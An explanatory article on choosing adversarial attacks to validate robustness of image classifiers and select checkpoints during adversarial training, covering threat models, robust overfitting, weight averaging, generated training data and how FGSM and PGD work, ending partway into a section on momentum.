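# Choosing adversarial attacks to validate robustness and select model checkpoints

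## What an attack measures, and its three uses in building a robust model

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An adversarial attack is the procedure that searches for the change, and a model is adversarially robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In a typical example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), VGG-19, a network for recognising objects, correctly labels a picture as a tiger cat, but may label it as a bus after a slight and specific change to the pixel values that people often cannot see.

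Random noise of the same size rarely does this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why with a simple linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign. An image has thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect on the sum cancels out.

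Sampling is therefore a poor way to find out how a model behaves at its worst. If a system fails on one random trial in a billion, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). An attack searches for the failure directly.

### The threat model

Whether a model is robust depends on what it should be robust to. A threat model defines this by specifying what the attacker wants, what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues treat a threat model as a condition of doing science, since without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

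An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "harmless" for a piece of malware. Robustness figures for image classifiers usually refer to untargeted attacks.

The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change. Researchers mostly measure this size with one of two norms, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value in the image to change at once, each by up to about 3% of its range. The l-2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. An l-2 budget of 0.5 allows one of those values to change by half its range if no others change, or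 all of them to change by about 2.3/255 each.

These budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. The budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label cannot change. Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits, and Carlini and colleagues call the whole family of threat models highly limited. They defend it because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

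What the attacker knows decides which kinds of attack are possible:

- A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the model's loss (its training measure of error).
- A score-based attacker can only send inputs and read off the model's probabilities or logits (its raw output scores), and may estimate the gradient from how those numbers move.
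- A decision-based attacker sees only the final label. This is the most realistic setting for a commercial service, but it can take tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026).
- A transfer attacker finds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one, relying on the fact that different models often make the same mistakes.

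The last three are black-box access. Developers who validate their own model have the weights, so they can use white-box attacks. One reason to do so is Kerckhoffs' principle from security, which holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that is robust to every white-box attacker within the budget is also robust to black-box attackers within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

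### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For n images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, the image counts as a failure if even one change in $\Delta$ makes the label wrong.

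Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. An attack replaces the minimum with whatever change it finds, which gives a different quantity, accuracy under attack. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images finds adversarial examples for 400 of them. Anyone can confirm those 400 failures by running the altered images through the model. The other 600 images may have no adversarial examples, or the search may have stopped too early or gone the wrong way. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and it could be zero.

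Adding another attack can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it. The right way to combine attacks is to count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds on it.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier proves, for particular inputs, that no allowed change alters the label, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs with such a proof. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, often well above the certified figure.

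Accuracy under attack can therefore err in only one direction, towards making the model look robust, whereas ordinary test accuracy is as likely to be too low as too high. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points this out and calls the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The paper shows that this gap can be very large. One defence for ImageNet, which cleaned each image with a denoising network before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 against examples transferred from the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues ran a gradient attack through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

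Their CIFAR-10 results matter more for choosing between models, because they show that attacks of unequal strength can rank two models in the wrong order. At 8/255, a defence called PixelDefend scored 75% against a one-step transfer attack, while an adversarially trained network scored 47% against a gradient attack. Uesato and colleagues then ran a stronger, gradient-free attack on both. PixelDefend fell to about 10%, but the other network's score barely changed, because the new attack succeeded on only 0.2% of the images where the gradient attack had failed.

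Published figures need the same caution. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, at the 8/255 budget. The 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy at that budget, though it is much better tested than PixelDefend's 75%.

The figure is also an average over images. It reflects the worst change found for each image, but does not show how fragile the weakest images are. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for fragile cases. Before training, they gave a wrong label to a small share of the training images, choosing ones that were probably close to a boundary between classes. After adversarial training, they took the planted images for which the model had learned the wrong label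 and tried to restore the original label with a change of at most 8/255. They succeeded on 91.10% of these, while a conventional attack on ordinary images succeeded on 36.82%. Some of that difference is probably built in, since a planted image still looks like its true class, but the result does show that some images can be much more fragile than the average suggests.

### Training against an attack

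The main way to make a classifier robust is to attack it while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of this adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner problem is an attack, which keeps the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change to a given image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on those altered images. Training alternates between the two by attacking a batch of images, updating the weights on the altered images, and then repeating both steps on the next batch with the new weights.

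The inner maximum is as hard to find as the minimum in the definition of robust accuracy, so in practice a short attack is used to approximate it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change within the budget. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

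### Three uses, three sets of demands

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, typically at the end of an epoch (one pass through the training data). Training produces many checkpoints, and someone has to choose which to keep. After adversarial training, the last checkpoint is often a bad choice because of robust overfitting, in which the model gradually loses robustness on unseen data.

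For this reason developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between checkpoints and settings, and the test set to measure the final choice. Choosing on the test set inflates the published score, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a checkpoint chosen on separate data was almost as robust as the best one available. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose a checkpoint using only those. It misclassified 46.9% of test images under attack, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint they could have chosen using the test set.

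An attack is involved at each of these stages. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, spelled out all three in one protocol for CIFAR-10:

| Purpose | Data | Attack | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making training examples | Training set | PGD-10 | At every training step |
| Selecting a checkpoint | 1,024 validation images | PGD-40 | Throughout training |
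| Reporting a result | Full test set | Two attacks from AutoAttack, then one called MultiTargeted, with 100 to 200 steps and 5 to 10 restarts each | Once, on the chosen model |

Speed matters most in training, where the attack runs on every image in every epoch. Running PGD-10 on about 49,000 images takes about 490,000 attack steps per epoch. Strength still matters, because a very weak attack can teach the model to defeat that attack without becoming robust. Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces models with misleading gradients unless the developer takes special care. They found no significant gain from using more than ten.

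The reporting attack runs only once, and other people will rely on its result, so it should be as strong as the developer's compute allows. In this protocol, an image that survives every attack has been through about 3,000 attack steps, and a full run takes as many steps as tens of epochs of training. Repeating that for every checkpoint would take far more compute than the training itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues were already using an attack for selection in 2014. Their network's ordinary validation error had gone flat, but its error on adversarial validation images had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. An attack used for selection must take little compute, since it runs again for each checkpoint and each training run. PGD-40 on 1,024 images takes about 41,000 steps, a twelfth of what the training attack uses in one epoch. The attack only has to rank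 the checkpoints correctly, not measure their exact robust accuracy. If it overstates every checkpoint's accuracy by eight points, the best one still scores highest. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint has a true robust accuracy of 50% and scores 53% in validation, while another has 45% and scores 55% because the attack happens to work badly on it. The developer would keep the second checkpoint, even though it is less robust.

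That is why the attacks also need some independence from each other. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, however strong it seems, because the model has been tuned against it. Gowal and colleagues found an extreme case with MART, a variant of adversarial training. One of their MART models kept 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20, a close relative of the usual training attack, but only 60.63% under their reporting attacks. Selection is also a form of tuning, because picking the highest of a few hundred scores favours any checkpoint on which the selection attack happened to fail. If the reporting attack failed in the same way, the published accuracy would be too high.

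A good reporting attack would expose the inflated score, but it could not recover a better checkpoint that the developer had already discarded. The developer therefore has to decide before training starts which attack will generate the training examples, which will select the checkpoint, and which will produce the final score.

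## Why the last checkpoint is often not the one to keep

Developers can usually train an ordinary image classifier for as long as is practical and keep the final weights, because its accuracy on new images tends to hold steady or improve even after it classifies every training image correctly. In adversarial training, the final weights can be less robust than earlier ones. Rice and colleagues showed this in 2020 by repeating Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracking the error under PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack. After that, the training error kept falling, but the test error rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

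They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried, which included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes):

| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
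| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a robust model that another group had released, and its accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Under l-2 budgets, error increased less on CIFAR-10, by 2.7 points, but more on ImageNet, by 31.8 points. These declines happen over many epochs, whereas catastrophic overfitting, a separate failure of single-step training, took only 75 batches in a run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026).

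Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang, Pang and colleagues note in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) that many blame a shortage of data, because a network needs more images to learn robustness that carries over to new images than it does for ordinary accuracy. In one of their runs on the standard CIFAR-10 training set, the final network's accuracy under attack was nearly 60 percentage points higher on training images than on test images.

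Accuracy on unaltered images can rise while robustness falls, so selecting a checkpoint requires testing it with an attack. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Between the best checkpoint and the last, its accuracy under attack fell from 44.11% to 37.23%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 80.02% to 82.50%. A developer choosing between those two checkpoints by accuracy on unaltered images would have kept the less robust one.

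### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

Rice and colleagues first looked for a way to train to the end without losing robustness. Lowering the learning rate more gradually gave smoother curves, but the network still overfitted, and its best checkpoint was worse than with abrupt cuts. Wider networks were more robust overall but also overfitted. The usual remedies for overfitting helped only partly. The most effective remedy that used no extra data was cutout, which masks a random patch of each training image, and it left an error of 48.8% at the end of training.

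Early stopping did better, with 46.9% on the same type of network. The developer measures accuracy under attack on held-out images throughout training and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. Goodfellow and colleagues had done something similar in 2014, but early stopping became a default part of adversarial training only after the 2020 results.

Those results also changed how researchers saw TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019. Plain adversarial training uses only the altered images to update the weights. TRADES splits the loss into two parts:

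$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is low when the correct class has a high probability on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an allowed change can move the probabilities, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

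The published TRADES result on CIFAR-10 was 43.4% error under a 20-step attack, and many researchers took it as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, they got 44.1% error at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the last. The published figure depended on keeping an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues then picked the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training, using the same network design and attack, and got 42.3% error. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the recent training methods.

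Gowal and colleagues disagreed later that year. They used a validation set to stop training early for both methods, then tested the chosen models with the stronger attacks they used for reporting results. Under these attacks, TRADES had 51.91% accuracy, compared with 50.80% for plain adversarial training. With 500,000 extra training images, the figures were 59.45% and 58.41%.

The difference in test attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Under a 40-step gradient attack, Gowal and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models were almost tied, at 53.85% for TRADES and 53.87% for plain adversarial training, and TRADES moved ahead only under stronger attacks. Plain training closed that lead, reaching 51.81%, when they made the training budget 20% larger than the test budget. The methods differ by about one point, but each can lose six or more if training runs to the end. Comparing an early checkpoint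 of one method with the last checkpoint of another therefore mostly measures the effect of stopping early.

### Choosing on data that the final test does not use

For both the 43.4% and 42.3% figures, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the lowest error on the test set and then reported that same error. An error reported this way tends to be too low, because the chosen checkpoint did best on those images partly by chance.

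Rice and colleagues removed this leak by choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training images, which raised test error by only 0.2 points. Although a sample of 1,000 images has sampling error, the choice was fairly easy because the validation curve closely followed the test curve and the decline was much larger than the noise. The result comes from one run of one network. A bias of 0.2 points hardly matters next to a decline of eight points, but it matters when two methods differ by one point. Searching over many settings as well as many epochs also makes it more likely that some checkpoint scores well by chance. Yan and colleagues, who selected their checkpoints on a small validation subset, warn that their protocol may introduce selection bias.

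### Weight averaging

The best epoch is hard to predict. Gowal and colleagues cut the learning rate at the same two epochs as Rice and colleagues, but their networks were most robust shortly after the second cut rather than the first. A developer who saves checkpoints too rarely or stops training at a fixed epoch can miss the most robust version of the network.

Weight averaging makes this less likely. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the developer keeps a second set, θ′, and after every update sets

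$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

With τ = 0.995, a common choice, each step moves the average 0.5% of the way to the current weights, so a set of weights loses half its influence after about 140 more updates. The developer then evaluates and keeps θ′. Averaging adds very little computation because it needs no extra passes through the network.

Gowal and colleagues found that averaging model weights raised accuracy under the attacks they used for reporting by 1.41 points when training on CIFAR-10 alone, and by 0.73 points with extra images. The averaged model also held its peak robustness for about 25 epochs, so choosing a checkpoint several epochs from the best one reduced robustness only slightly.

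Weight averaging does not prevent the later decline. Wang and colleagues used it with TRADES, and without extra data they still lost nine points by the end of a 400-epoch run. Averaging over a longer period may help more. *MEAT* (2024) combines weights from several epochs, which reduced the gap between the best and last checkpoints from 2.29 points to 0.13 for TRADES, but only from 4.46 to 2.97 for MART. Those figures come from PGD-20, which Gowal and colleagues had shown to be a weak test for MART in particular.

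### What generated images change

If a shortage of data causes robust overfitting, more data should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They used a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images and generated images of each class with it, so every new image had a label.

They trained the same network for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Every epoch had 50,000 images, so the extra data did not lengthen training. In a typical run, 15,000 of these were original and 35,000 were generated. The table compares the AutoAttack test accuracy at 8/255 of the checkpoint with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on validation images with that of the last checkpoint.

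| Generated images | Epoch of selected checkpoint | Accuracy of selected checkpoint | Accuracy of last checkpoint | Loss from keeping the last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
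| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

With 500,000 or more images, the gap is no larger than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their settings five times and got a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

The pattern fits the idea that the network memorises images it trains on too often. A 400-epoch run with 35,000 generated images per epoch uses 14 million in total. The network therefore trains on each generated image about 280 times if the pool contains 50,000, and about 28 times if it contains 500,000. If the pool contains 50 million, the run leaves most of them unused.

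Longer training also becomes useful with generated images. With 20 million of them, the last checkpoint improved from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400, and it was never more than 0.05 points worse than the selected checkpoint. Without generated images, the best checkpoint came at about epoch 87 whether the run lasted 400 or 800 epochs, so most of the training was wasted. Wang and colleagues concluded that early stopping is "less important" with generated data but kept it as their default.

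In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later used even more images, training on up to 300 million generated ones and reaching 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In their runs to study the effect of scale, they used nearly every image only once, which should leave little room for overfitting. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call Wang and colleagues' recipe arguably the most effective remedy so far. They also applied it to ImageNet, where 4 million generated images raised one network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 49.40% to 54.34%.

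### When selection still matters

Many developers lack a suitable generator or the compute to use one, and poor images help less. Wang and colleagues got 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack using a million images from a generator run for 5 denoising steps, compared with 63.35% using 20 steps.

Without extra data, the gap is still large. Besides the seven-point drop on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues found a drop from 22.22% to 8.40% on ImageNet for a network they trained against both l-infinity and l-1 attacks (the l-1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

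The size of the gap also depends on the budget and the optimiser. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger budgets and fairly mild at 2/255. Yan and colleagues saw almost none at 8/255 when they trained a large network with SAM, an optimiser designed to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The network's accuracy under l-infinity attack was 46.08% at the best checkpoint and 46.20% at the last. SAM needs two backward passes for each weight update, which makes training slower.

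The last checkpoint can be slightly worse than the selected one under one attack but much worse under another. Yan and colleagues trained another network against both l-infinity and l-1 attacks, using the optimiser Muon, and selected the checkpoint by its l-infinity accuracy. From that checkpoint to the end of training, accuracy fell from 39.99% to 37.87% under l-infinity attack and from 47.68% to 11.10% under l-1 attack. If the threat model includes several kinds of change, the attack used to select the checkpoint has to cover all of them.

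Robustness can also swing from one epoch to the next without any steady decline. Rice and colleagues saw this when they added 500,000 real photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. The lowest error was 40.2%, but the average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, with a spread of more than four points. They attributed the difference mainly to these swings, not to overfitting. In such a run, the last checkpoint may be good or bad, and the developer can find out only by running a validation attack.

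Even when the last checkpoint is as good as any other, the developer still has to choose between training runs and between settings. Because adversarial training is noisier than ordinary training, Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting and kept the one with the higher validation accuracy under PGD-40. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues gained about one point under AutoAttack by raising β from 2 to 5. Using a selection attack to rank models correctly is much harder when the difference is that small than when it is an eight-point decline.

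## Running a gradient attack, from one step to many

Most of the scores so far came from PGD with 10 to 40 steps, while the simplest gradient attack takes only one. How well PGD separates two similar models depends on the number of steps, their size, and where the attack starts.

### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces the loss with a linear approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of the original image $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

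$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

As in the linear model described earlier, the sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases its own term, which gives

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This raises the approximate loss by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, and the attacker then clips the pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1.

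For a linear model with two classes, no attack within the budget can do better than FGSM. Call the classes $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and let the model predict the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, and a change $\delta$ adds exactly $y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to it. By the same argument as before, the most damaging change is $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. FGSM always finds this change because the usual loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, rises whenever the margin falls, so its gradient has the sign of $-y\,w_i$ at every pixel of every image.

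An image is therefore safe if its margin is larger than $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this formula to calculate the robust error of linear classifiers exactly, without any search. Even an accurate linear classifier can fail on most images under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% of those altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

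Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss further away. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for a linear approximation to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a straight line from the image. The switches were more frequent in the FGSM direction than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind their argument.

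FGSM still fools many undefended networks, but it can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A budget of 2/255 roughly halved the accuracy, and accuracy then stayed near that level until the budget reached 32/255. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would do at least as well with it on every image. FGSM gains less from the larger budget because it moves every pixel by the full amount and never tries a smaller change.

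### Many steps

The basic iterative method, from the same paper, applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α. After each step, it clips the image to keep it within the budget, then computes a new gradient. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and their version became the standard form of PGD. The two attacks are otherwise nearly identical, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, implements the basic iterative method as PGD without a random start.

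For an l-infinity budget, the full procedure for one image is:

```
repeat for each restart:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x            (keep pixel values valid)
    repeat k times:
        if the model misclassifies x + δ: stop and return x + δ
        g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)              (signed step)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)               (project onto the budget)
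        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x        (keep pixel values valid)
    if the model misclassifies x + δ: stop and return x + δ
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Projecting a change onto the budget means replacing it with the nearest allowed change. Under the l-infinity norm, any value above ε becomes ε and any value below −ε becomes −ε. Checking for success at each step takes almost no extra compute, because the forward pass needed for the gradient also produces the model's prediction.

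The random start makes restarts useful. The basic iterative method always begins at the original image, so on an ordinary classifier a second run would follow the same path as the first.

For an l-2 budget, the best step under the linear approximation follows the gradient itself and not its sign:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

If the length of δ then exceeds ε, the projection multiplies every value by $\epsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, which shortens δ without changing its direction. Clipping to valid pixel values comes last and cannot push the length above ε again, because it only moves pixels towards their original values. An $L_2$ step moves pixels with large gradients furthest, whereas a signed step moves every pixel by the same amount.

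### A one-dimensional example

A model with a single input value is enough to show how these attacks can fail. Let d be the change in units of ε, so that the allowed range runs from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

$$m(d)=4(d-0.5)^2-0.2.$$

At the original input (d = 0), the margin is 0.8 and the model is correct. The margin is negative between about 0.28 and 0.72, so adversarial examples fill more than a fifth of the allowed range. At each step, the attack moves d in the direction that lowers the margin. With two classes, this also raises the cross-entropy loss.

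| Attack, starting at 0 | Values of d | Lowest margin found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0, 1 | 0.8 | Fails |
| PGD, step size 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | −0.2 | Succeeds at the second step |
| PGD, step size 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.8 | Fails after any number of steps |
| PGD, step size 0.01, ten steps | 0, 0.01, …, 0.1 | 0.44 | Fails, but would succeed at step 28 |

At d = 0 the slope is −4, so FGSM correctly increases d. But it jumps over the whole region of adversarial examples and lands on d = 1, where the margin is 0.8 again. With half the budget, it would have landed on d = 0.5 and succeeded.

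PGD with step size 1 makes the same jump. At d = 1 the slope is +4, so the next step goes back to 0, and the attack alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A million steps of size 1 are therefore weaker here than two steps of size 0.25. Ten steps of size 0.01 also fail, because they end before reaching the nearest adversarial example.

Restarts can make the attack with step size 1 succeed. From a uniformly random start, it finds an adversarial example about 45% of the time, and at least one of ten starts succeeds 99.7% of the time. A real image has thousands of pixel values, so ten random starts cover far less of the allowed range.

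### What steps, step size and restarts each buy

Extra steps let an attack move further and correct its direction more often. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7 at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. FGSM's single step caused most of the drop, but going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points, several times the difference between TRADES and plain adversarial training.

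The number of steps times the step size is the furthest a pixel value can move. Ten steps of 2/255 can move it 20/255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move 8/255 up or down, so its allowed range is 16/255 wide. The attack can move a value from the centre of that range to an edge in four steps, or from one edge to the other in eight of the ten steps. It may need to cross most of the range because the best change under the linear approximation puts every pixel at an edge, and a random start may put a pixel near the wrong one.

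Many published settings have less room to spare:

| Attack | Budget | Steps and step size | Total travel ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 10 of 1/255 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8/255 | 20 of 2/255 | 5 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 2.5 |
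| Rice and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 5 of 0.9/255 | 1.1 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10, l-2 | 128/255 | 10 of 15/255 | 1.2 |

To reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image, an attack's number of steps times its step size, divided by the perturbation limit, must be at least 1. Crossing the whole range requires at least 2. The 40-step MNIST attack covers less of its range than the 7-step CIFAR-10 attack. Kurakin and colleagues chose just enough steps to reach the edge while keeping the computation manageable.

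Once an attack can cross the range, reducing the step size may help more than increasing the total distance it can travel. *ME-Net* (2019) describes a defence that masks random parts of an image and reconstructs them. In its tests of three step sizes, smaller steps such as 2/255 made PGD stronger against both this defence and ordinary adversarial training, because they allow a finer search. Smaller steps also need more computation to cover the same distance. As a rule of thumb, Carlini and colleagues suggest making the number of steps proportional to the budget divided by the step size. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million.

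Restarts protect against an unlucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. A restart is therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, but a slightly higher one is enough to change the label of an image that was already close to failing. On their MNIST network, restarts made a clear difference:

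| Steps per run | Runs | Maximum steps per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps removed 1.4 points of accuracy using 60 extra steps per image, while 19 extra runs removed 2.8 points but took 760 extra steps. On this network, longer runs were the better choice when computation was limited. Restarts matter more in a final test, and Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well there.

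They also suggest checking whether an attack has enough steps by doubling the number and seeing if it succeeds more often. The one-dimensional example shows why this is not sufficient. Doubling the steps of PGD with step size 1 changes nothing, so the attack passes the test even though it has missed an easy adversarial example. Varying the step size, which Carlini and colleagues also recommend, would reveal the problem. Plotting the loss after each step can also help. If the loss keeps going down as well as up, the step size may be too large.

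Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of steps. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and such small steps did not give better final results. A label such as "PGD-40" is therefore incomplete without the step size, the number of restarts and the type of starting point.

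### Momentum

Plain PGD uses only the latest gradient, so a pixel whose gradient changes sign at every step moves back and forth. Momentum reduces this by combining the latest gradient with earlier ones. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total $v$ and update it at each step:

$$v\leftarrow\mu v+\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_1},\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v).$$

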